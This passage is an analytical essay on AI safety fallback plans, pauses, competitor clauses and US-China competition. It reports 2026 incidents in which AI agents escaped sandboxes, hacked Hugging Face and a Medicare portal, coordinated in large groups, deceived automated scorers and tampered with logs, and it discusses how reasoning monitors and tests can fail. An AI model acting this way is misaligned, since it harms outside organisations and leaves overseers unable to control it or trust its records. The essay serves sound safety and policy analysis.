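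The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three, which scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute also looked for a public, numerical limit on the risk that control or alignment fails, and found none at any of the nine. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute it had an internal strategy, which outsiders can't check.

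The index also shows that a developer can remove a fallback gradually. Google DeepMind's first safety framework said "we would put on hold further deployment or development" in certain cases. The second version said only that a response might involve a hold, and later versions contain no such commitment. Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its highest risk threshold with one to develop with mitigations. Including Anthropic and OpenAI, four leading developers have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

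Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all expressed support for being able to slow or pause development together. According to the Future of Life Institute, these proposals leave open what would start a pause, what would end it and who would judge. They would therefore rate "partial" at best.

OpenAI can receive both a D+ and a "full" because the two ratings measure different things. Its rule for Critical models rates "full" because it is written down with all three parts. The index reviewers asked whether the company was likely to keep control of a superintelligence, and one rule that its own leaders can interpret does little to make that likely. The reviewers sensibly recommend that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

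The index has limits. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and the evidence predates Amodei's autumn essays and OpenAI's November statement. One indicator, outside the existential safety domain, is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with a halt. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the French company Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, but that hardly excuses having no published plan for extreme risks, since a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

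### Plans that fall back on each other

If a state builds superintelligence in defiance of MIRI's halt, MIRI's plan is for the other states to sabotage the project, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use the resulting delay to develop verification, which would bring them closer to MIRI's agreement. A government that gave up on the halt would therefore turn to sabotage, use the delay to work towards inspections, and need sabotage again if someone evaded the inspectors.

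This circle isn't necessarily a defect, because the threat of sabotage and the inspections would support each other. The threat might make China more willing to accept inspectors, and inspectors would make sabotage less common.

It becomes a defect when both routes fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt has a 40% chance of working, and that sabotage would rescue half of the cases in which it fails. The combined chance of success is 70%. But if half of the halt's failures happen because nobody finds the secret data centre, sabotage can't help in those cases, because nobody knows where to attack. If it still rescues half of the other failures, the combined chance falls to 55%.

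*We need breadth first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Google's safety plan of April 2025 the best from any frontier company, but lists eight conditions that must all hold for it to succeed. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight held would be only 43%. The post argues for plans that succeed if any one of several conditions is true. A fallback adds such an alternative only if it relies on something different from the main route.

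Companies and governments could also end up waiting for each other. If alignment proves unsolvable, Anthropic would sound the alarm so that the world's institutions can stop dangerous development. OpenAI wants an international organisation to coordinate slowdowns. Both fallbacks resemble the main plans of MIRI and ControlAI, which lack political support. Ministers may well wait for the companies to produce convincing evidence of danger, while the companies say they have to build frontier models to get that evidence. Even if everyone behaves reasonably, they could still be waiting when the first superintelligence arrives.

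The companies' competitor clauses also create a smaller circular dependency between them. If two companies each judged the other careless, both could continue under their own rules without breaking a promise.

Plan A borrows from almost all the other plans. It begins with an agreement like MIRI's but less strict, and protects it with a threat like MAIM's. Each of its alternatives if negotiations fail resembles something in the other documents. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* also eventually needs a treaty with China, although AI systems negotiate it.

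Sabotaging somebody else's project and stopping one's own are the only two ways out of these circles that require no agreement with a rival. A government that expects diplomacy to fail should find out now how well either would work.

### Reasons for having no fallback

The best defence for Scher and colleagues at MIRI is that every alternative is unacceptable. They consider licensing, better defences, a joint global project and racing ahead while slowing opponents, and conclude that preventing superintelligence until the risks are under control is "the only acceptable solution". OpenAI's leaders argued almost the reverse in 2023, that preventing superintelligence was too risky and difficult to attempt, so a government that accepted both arguments would have no option left.

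Every alternative to a halt may be unacceptable, but some can still be worse than others. A doctor who thinks a patient needs surgery should still have advice for a patient who refuses it. If one option carries a 50% risk of extinction and another carries 40%, choosing the less risky one matters more than most things a government will ever do.

Scher and colleagues come close to accepting this. They write that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk compared with the current race, but might not be enough. A negotiator who can't get a pause of decades could ask for this shorter one, and the paper could easily have presented it as the next-best offer.

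The MIRI team may have the same tactical reason as ControlAI for not discussing second-best options, but officials who have refused a halt still need to know what to do next.

A narrower purpose is one defence for omitting a fallback. It is a complete defence of *AI 2027*, which is a forecast, and a good defence of MIRI's draft, which MIRI presents as an illustrative example and an end goal for AI governance. It is a weak defence of *A Narrow Path*, which aimed to be a comprehensive plan, and of OpenAI's June 2026 plan, which came too late to count as initial thinking.

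*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* questions whether people need a plan at all. It argues that a plan suits situations like starting a company, where doing nothing means certain failure and success requires hitting several goals. It considers AI risk different because there is a decent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the people working on it achieve little more. It therefore favors a playbook, a set of measures that each improve the odds. A playbook has no main route that could fail, so the lack of a fallback matters less.

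This is a good description of Anthropic's research portfolio, where safety testing is still useful if interpretability disappoints. It doesn't help MIRI, which thinks the default is extinction. It also doesn't help with decisions that a company can't spread over many small bets. If Anthropic's measures all did badly, somebody would still have to decide whether to train the next model.

### A plan in tiers

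*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), a LessWrong post, takes non-adoption as its starting point. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped to write *AI 2040*, sets out a different plan for each level of political will:

- Plan A needs strong international cooperation. It allows about ten years for heavy investment in safety while AI develops slowly and under control.
- Plan B needs only the American government, which secures one to three years of lead time for safety work.
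- Plan C needs only the leading AI company, which spends a lead of two to nine months on alignment. It then hands the work over to AI systems quickly, in a rougher way than anybody would like.
- Plan D assumes that the institutions barely care. A small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power.

A fifth plan, E, assumes even less support.

This tiered set of plans would be rated "full" for non-adoption, unlike any plan in the table. It covers the case where the political will for a better plan is missing, and it gives each tier its own action and actor. The change of actor is the most useful part, because a safety team at a careless company can start on Plan D without waiting for the president, while still believing in Plan A.

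The lower tiers also leave less time for research. Plan A allows ten years, while Plan C allows at most nine months. Researchers under Plan C would need to choose different projects, since a research programme that produces results in year six is useless to them. Anyone who expects to end up with Plan C should be testing quick methods now, even while lobbying for a treaty.

The published plans mostly address the top tiers. MIRI and ControlAI write for a world with enough political will for Plan A. *Superintelligence Strategy* is useful to a government acting without its rivals' consent, which puts it closer to Plan B. Anthropic and OpenAI have policies that could matter under Plan C, although each company would have to decide in advance to use up any lead it has. None of the plans includes advice for the small team in Plan D, even though that tier is the easiest to reach.

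Tiers are less helpful if a plan is adopted and then breaks down, because the lower ones may no longer be available. *AI 2040*'s deal would keep the United States and China roughly level and make frontier companies publish their algorithms. If the deal collapsed in its sixth year, the leading company might not have a nine-month lead to use, and the world could go straight from Plan A to Plan D. The negotiators would need to prepare for that before signing, for example by keeping a team and a reserve of computing power ready for emergency safety work.

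A government also has to decide when to move down a tier. It can always believe that one more summit will produce an agreement, but each month of talks uses up time that Plan B or C would need. It could set a deadline for its first choice, say 18 months after negotiations begin, and start funding the next plan well before then. Sabotage should come late in the order, because a government can leave talks and return to them, but China will be much less willing to negotiate after an attack on its data centres.

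## Would anyone notice in time that the main route had failed?

A fallback is only useful if someone notices the failure in time to act on it. For example, a government can't sabotage a project it hasn't found, and a company won't shelve a model it believes is safe.

The plans disagree about how likely anyone is to notice in time. Anthropic's portfolio assumes that research will produce convincing evidence if alignment is failing. In *AI 2027*, researchers find such evidence, and a leak makes it public about three months before it is too late to regain control. MIRI thinks that nobody can predict when AI will become dangerous, and that governments therefore shouldn't wait for signs. Anthropic conceded part of this in 2023, when it warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very late.

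In 2026, AI agents at several companies broke into the computers of real organisations. These incidents were much smaller than the failures the plans describe, but they show how long people took to notice them.

### Four incidents and their delays

The best-documented case began when OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, both of which it had meant to keep off the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents running on these models got online on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's own reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, which fits OpenAI's dates. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion that week and announced it on 16 July,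 but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI found the connection four days later.

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The agency saw the email the next day.

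Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a Russian news report, mentions a similar case in which Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during tests in May. It is unclear when Google found out.

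| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | OpenAI |
| Claude models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
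| Gemini at three companies | May | Unclear | By late September | Unclear |

OpenAI needed 12 days to trace the Hugging Face attack. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed sources who say the FBI knew of the attack before OpenAI noticed it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and another 29 days to tell Australia. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months or more.

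The victims were mostly worse than the developers at noticing breaches. Hugging Face caught its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Australia's government systems also failed to detect the Medicare breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

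The table includes only incidents that someone eventually noticed, so it can't show how often incidents go unnoticed. Anthropic started looking on 23 July only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days earlier. It searched 141,006 test runs and had found all three break-ins by the next day. The evidence was easy to find, and some of it had been in the company's records since April.

### Warnings that people saw and didn't act on

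OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face:

- On 8 May, an agent in training tried to get onto the internet and failed. Within a week, agents were leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service.
- By 26 May, agents had got online through that service. Around then, an internal team saw some of the messages and instances of forbidden internet access.
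- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and made some repairs, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later.

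OpenAI admits that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The leaders in charge of incident detection hadn't understood how much it mattered that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as both missing warnings and failing to act on them. The failure to act seems to have mattered more. By 5 July, OpenAI's staff knew something serious had happened.

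This sequence partly supports Anthropic's hope that dangerous behaviour develops gradually. About nine weeks passed between the first failed attempt and the attack on Hugging Face, and the behaviour got worse in steps that left plenty of evidence.

It also supports MIRI's view that dangerous abilities are hard to predict. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Together, the agents achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. OpenAI was testing how well agents could hack on their own, so its test wasn't designed to measure what hundreds could do together.

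The on-call staff's decision resembles the one in *AI 2027*, where officials agree to shut down any data centre with suspicious activity and then don't. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. When its monitors raise a severe alarm, responders are expected to pause the work unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a big improvement, because the people who want to continue now have to produce the evidence. If the rule had applied on 27 June, the responders would probably have stopped the test, since the alarm was real.

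### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can have people or other AI systems read it. Such monitoring would have worked well in July. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and often wrote openly about deceiving the program that scored their work.

But OpenAI had focused this kind of monitoring on its internal coding agents, not on research like the hacking tests. When it later searched the reasoning from past training, it found that cheating had increased during the runs that led to the attack. In one run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. OpenAI could have discovered much of this before July.

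Written reasoning may become less useful, because it helps only while a model writes down what it is really doing. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained successful alterations, all small. The agents showed little interest in changing their written reasoning, although it would have given them away. One seemed unsure whether anybody was recording its thoughts. Reports of the incident are now public, so future models may well learn from them that their reasoning is recorded.

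OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure, unless the two investigations looked at different copies of the records. The discrepancy matters because a monitor that reads a falsified record could miss an attack.

Companies could also make a model's written reasoning less reliable by accident. A company in a hurry would be tempted to penalise the model whenever a monitor found bad intentions in its reasoning, because the alarms would stop. But this could train the model to hide those intentions, which the researchers in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* take care to avoid.

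There is also far too much for people to read. Hugging Face had to use AI to analyse its attacker's actions, and so did the investigators at OpenAI. A post that appears to be by one of the OpenAI investigators, reproduced by The Code, says they had no strong reason to think the AI systems helping them would sabotage the investigation, but that overseeing AI "looks like it is going to get harder". A company that suspected its best model of scheming would have to investigate using either a weaker model or the suspected model itself.

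### Do models behave the same when nobody is testing them?

Most of what a developer knows about a new model comes from tests. A model that can recognise a test might behave well during it and badly elsewhere, so good results would be very weak evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

Anthropic's incidents involved the reverse mistake. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests had left them online. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned that releasing its malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026, and the software ran on 15 real systems. The third model, an internal one, stopped when it realised it had broken into a real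 company.

Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but warns that the three cases weren't a controlled comparison. A safer conclusion is that a model's beliefs about its situation can change what it does. Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought nothing was real, and a model that thinks people are watching might hold back.

OpenAI also found that behaviour depends on the setting. In a test it wrote after the attack, models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. A developer may therefore learn little from a result in one setting about how a model will behave in another, including the research environments where companies first use their most capable models.

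The longer OpenAI's agents worked on a problem, the more likely they were to start probing their surroundings and join the others, so a test could also miss this behaviour by being too short. METR estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, but it can only do this with tasks long enough to challenge them. Tasks that take weeks are slow and expensive to create, and people must be paid to attempt them for comparison. As models improve, evaluators will find it harder to test the long tasks in which problems are most likely to appear.

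### How much notice would the plans need?

None of these incidents was a loss of control on the scale the plans describe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better score on a test, and Anthropic found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could still turn off the responsible model, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of it. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack.

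The delays are still worrying, because the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. A model that tried to hide from people would probably take longer to catch. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Noticing in time also depends on how fast AI is improving. In OpenAI's example of Critical self-improvement, each generation takes four weeks. At that pace, a model whose misbehaviour took 54 days to find would be almost two generations old, and it might have helped build both of its successors.

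MIRI's draft agreement gives an accused state five days to explain itself. If another country had complained about the Medicare breach, the American government would have had to ask OpenAI, which might not have known about it for weeks. A company would surely know about its own forbidden training run, but perhaps not about everything its agents did during it. The sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* requires less detailed information, since spies only have to discover that a rival has begun a recursion. They would find it much harder to learn that the rival was losing control of it, because the rival might not know this itself.

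### What would settle the question

A developer could stage failures to learn how quickly its staff would catch a real one. A small team would secretly place a model trained to sabotage safety research among the company's ordinary models, and time how long their colleagues took to notice and stop it. They should repeat the test with a model whose reasoning nobody can read, and with one trained to hide from monitors. OpenAI is already adding automated checks of whether its security controls work, but the events of June and July suggest that it also needs to test the people who receive the alarms.

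Outside investigators could find out whether dangerous behaviour usually gives early warning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR wants them to determine whether misbehaviour appeared suddenly, whether particular training runs had reinforced it, and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and the company's own investigation was outside their scope, so most of what is known about when OpenAI noticed the misbehaviour comes from OpenAI.

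If staff reliably caught the hidden saboteurs within a few days, a company could reasonably continue until it saw evidence of danger. If they caught only the models whose reasoning they could read, that approach would work only while models kept writing down their intentions. If they missed most of the saboteurs, a promise to stop when evidence appeared would offer very little protection, and MIRI's case for stopping earlier would be much stronger.

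## Can one company or country stop on its own?

A company that notices in time that its alignment methods have failed can stop, but its rivals may carry on. OpenAI's rule for Critical models and Amodei's remark that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in safe AI both involve one company halting its own work, so their value depends on whether that would achieve anything.

Optimists think a company or country that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety and still be ahead when it speeds up again. Greenblatt's Plan C and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* both rely on this. Pessimists reply that the lead soon runs out and passes to somebody less careful. Many people inside the companies agree. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees who petitioned in 2026 for an international slowdown said "intense competitive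 pressure" keeps any company from slowing down alone.

Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if the companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone may lose. The comparison is probably a little too gloomy. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each player would rather race even if the other has stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to slow down together. If they mean it, they are in a stag hunt, a game in which each player cooperates if confident that the others will. That problem is easier to solve because the players mainly need proof of what the others are doing.

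Whether pausing alone is worth the risk depends on how much care reduces the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company's superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 30% chance. A pause would cut the careful company's risk to 10%, but the rival might build superintelligence first. The pause lowers the overall risk if the chance that the rival overtakes is below one half. The argument against pausing alone is strongest if careful developers are much safer than careless ones but a few extra months wouldn't make them any safer.

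### How a competitor clause runs out

Anthropic and OpenAI both have competitor clauses in their safety policies. The simplest kind requires a developer with a dangerous model to pause, but only while it is ahead of its competitors.

Suppose a company called Alder is three months ahead of its competitor, Birch. Alder finds a serious problem and pauses on 1 January. Birch carries on at its usual speed, and by 1 April it has a model as good as the one Alder stopped at. Alder has lost its lead, so its rule lets it resume after three months at most, even if nobody has solved the problem.

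In practice, Alder's pause would probably be shorter. Anthropic's clause requires a "significant" lead, so if a lead of under a month doesn't count as significant, Alder may resume after two months. Alder also has to guess how far Birch has got, and Birch may not have released its best model. But if Birch slowed to half its usual speed, Alder's two months would become four. The longest pause is the difference between the lead and the smallest significant lead, divided by the rival's speed as a fraction of its usual speed.

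On 1 April, neither company is ahead, so neither has to stop. A clause requiring Birch to pause for as long as Alder did would avoid this, and Alder would no longer need a lead. But competitors who agree to hold back their products might break antitrust law. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language report, says OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

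Alder can also use its lead only once. If it pauses in January over a modest concern, it will have no lead left for a pause in June, when a more capable model gives it a much bigger concern. Alder therefore has a reason to save its lead, but it then has to trust itself to notice the problem in June.

### How far ahead is the United States?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (LessWrong user StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a law stopped every American company at once, they could therefore pause for longer before a rival caught up than any of them could alone. China has no lead, and if it stopped alone, the American companies would carry on as before.

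The December 2026 ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* discusses recent estimates by the research institute Epoch AI and the think tank IFP. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

| Source | American lead over China | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | About 6 months | Time for the nearest Chinese company to catch up if the United States paused |
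| Epoch AI | About 7 months on average | How far Chinese models have trailed the American frontier, by date of public release |
| ChinaTalk | About 9 months | Epoch's figure, plus two months because American companies hold back their best models for longer |
| IFP | About 13 months | The lead that America's extra computing power should give it if Chinese companies couldn't copy |

None of these figures measures how long a pause would delay superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody knows how long it would take to get there from today's frontier. Chinese companies would also have to get there without an American leader to follow, and they currently depend on one quite heavily.

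Much of that dependence is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. IFP estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation closes about half of that lead. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies gain even more by following, because they can also buy older training data cheaply, learn which methods work, and perhaps steal models. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would probably catch up and then slow down.

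AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly argues that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. It suggests that the United States could start with domestic rules and then try to expand them into an international agreement, which reverses the order in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*.

American companies could also give up some computing power without losing much of their lead, because each further improvement takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one did. If sixteen times as much computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about three, so companies that gave up half their chips would lose roughly three months of their lead. This is a crude calculation, but it suggests that companies would lose much less of their lead by slowing down than by stopping.

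ChinaTalk also considers a rule that makes American companies hold each finished model for longer before releasing it. If China gains six months by following the leader, an extra six-month delay would deprive it of roughly six months' worth of new models to learn from, and the American lead might not shrink at all. This kind of delay protects the lead best but does the least to prevent a loss of control, because companies would still be building more capable models, and a model kept inside the company can still deceive its developers or help design its successor.

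There are two good reasons to doubt how much an American slowdown would hold China back. First, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese companies will have less to lose from an American slowdown, although they will also be further behind. Second, these safeguards mostly hide a model's reasoning. Customers still see the code a model writes and the steps it takes, and competitors can train on both. ChinaTalk thinks coding is where Chinese companies have copied the most and are closest to the Americans. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

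### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some of their work in 2026, so there is a little evidence of what happens when they do.

| Company and time | What set it off | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run |
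| Anthropic, summer | Presumably the break-ins it discovered in July | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model got onto the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, autumn | GPT-6.1 Astra strayed outside its authorised scope in tests | The model's planned October release | Still on hold on 18 November |
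| Anthropic, November | No incident | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the time to attack its own research environments, repair them and expand its monitoring. OpenAI then resumed smaller training runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before starting the largest run. According to its *Path to Astra*, the hold on the largest run ended on 28 August.

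In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic described suspending particular tests and training environments. It did not stop all training.

The September pause has also ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Before resuming, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company admitting that agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and blocked internet access. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, but this does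 not rule out routes that take some effort.

METR and Redwood Research reported in October that their own pilot review had found several more weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI held back a finished model. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved its release. Research on later models evidently continued. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the scores OpenAI published in November include one for GPT-6.2 and a better one for an unnamed internal model.

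Anthropic's delay in November is the best evidence for the optimists, because no incident forced it. Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was reassigning more than 100 other employees. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. But Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up for part of the delay.

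Anthropic's other new measure is a waiting period. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Amodei, the chief executive, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He may lengthen Anthropic's period later, but for now it is less than a quarter of what he wants required of everyone. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition weakens a company's safety measures when it acts alone.

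None of these pauses was part of a published fallback plan. OpenAI was still rewriting the Preparedness Framework when it disclosed its summer pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as a recent decision and didn't claim the competitor clause had required it.

The companies could also expect their pauses to end. A company can close a hole in its network within weeks and can tell when it has done so. If alignment research had failed, nobody would know how long a fix would take or whether one existed. It is good news that the companies stopped for problems they expected to fix, but this is weak evidence that they would stop without expecting a fix.

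### Did rivals slow down or gain?

There is little sign that anyone slowed down because a rival had. A few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI published a proposal for limits on superintelligence but didn't match the delay. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost".

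A rival would have had trouble matching OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, so a company that had stopped out of solidarity could have waited three weeks longer than OpenAI did. Announcing the start and end of each pause on the day it happens would take very little effort and would make it easier for others to join.

There is also no good evidence that rivals gained. Eleven days is about an eighth of a three-month lead, and the effect of such a short pause on who has the best model would be hard to see. Anthropic's six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead, but it isn't over yet. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* says METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year before. At that speed, a six-week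 delay loses about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in late 2025.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, less than two weeks after the company went public, though the rise can't be attributed to the delay alone because a broker had also recommended the shares that day. UA.News cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks slowing down might suit the companies financially because each new generation of models costs much more than the last. The companies may therefore be overestimating the cost of a short pause. A long one could still be expensive, particularly if customers left for a competitor with a better model.

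Amodei's "Race to the Top" may be having some effect. He notes that since Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has advocated similar steps across the industry. But a company can admit evaluators without losing its lead. Rivals will copy a safety measure that requires little sacrifice much more readily than one that requires a lot, and stopping requires the most.

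### Tests for 2027

The next few months could show how much China depends on following American companies. OpenAI has been holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Global News reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. If ChinaTalk is right, Chinese models should improve more slowly, because their developers have fewer new American models to learn from. If Chinese companies kept improving their models at the same pace for a year, the case for an American slowdown without China would be much weaker. Researchers would have to allow for the new safeguards against distillation, which could slow China even if American companies released everything.

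To find out whether a pausing company loses ground, outsiders need to measure how fast it and its rivals are improving. OpenAI's perplexity scores help, but they measure only pretraining, the first stage of training. Mowshowitz points out that the scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages. The scores would not show a pause in reinforcement learning, which is what OpenAI mainly stopped in the summer. They could show Anthropic's delay in pretraining if Anthropic published its scores too.

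Somebody should also check what the delay achieved. Anthropic can count 18,000 repairs, but that count is little evidence that its next model will be better aligned. Its embedded evaluators could run the same alignment tests on the models from before and after the delay, and publish the results even if there was no improvement. If six weeks of work by many extra researchers made no measurable difference, it would be hard to argue that a leader can use a lead of a few months to make AI much safer.

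Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it did so while OpenAI caught up, it would be continuing a pause that its own competitor clause no longer required. That would be stronger evidence that a company can stop on its own than anything that happened in 2026.

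## Can an international halt be arranged late?

A company that pauses alone gains weeks or months, which won't be enough if alignment turns out to be very hard. Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, OpenAI's June 2026 plan and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* therefore all rely on governments acting together once the danger is clear.

MIRI thinks an international halt may no longer work if governments wait for a scare before arranging it. A scare makes them more willing to sign an agreement, but the agreement is harder to enforce after years of waiting.

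### The case for waiting

Governments rarely give up something valuable because of a danger nobody has seen, but politics moved faster in 2026 after OpenAI revealed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter about slowing down, and within two months American and Chinese officials had opened a dialogue on AI. The attack was not the only reason for this, but a worse incident would presumably move governments further.

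Waiting also lets people keep the benefits of better AI for longer. IFP, the think tank that estimated America's lead, warns that slowing frontier AI development could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. It suggests that governments decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous, and act only if somebody starts doing them. A rule like this might win over people who disagree about AI, because somebody who thinks AI will never fully automate research would expect to lose nothing by accepting a limit at that point.

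Inspections might also be easier if a halt came later. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would need constant physical access to chips at first, while engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms to do part of the inspectors' work. A halt that began once those mechanisms existed would need fewer inspections and could leave more chips free for harmless work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments have a 2% chance of agreeing to a halt today, and that it would then have an 80% chance of working. After a frightening incident, they might have a 30% chance of agreeing to a halt, but it would have only a 40% chance of working. The overall chance of success is 1.6% for the early halt and 12% for the late one. On numbers like these, waiting is much better, provided that the frightening incident isn't the catastrophe itself.

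### MIRI's case against it

MIRI's first objection is to that proviso. Scher and colleagues say the field has no reliable way to predict when AI systems will become dangerous, so a government that waits for the last safe moment will probably miss it. They also argue that enforcement gets harder every year.

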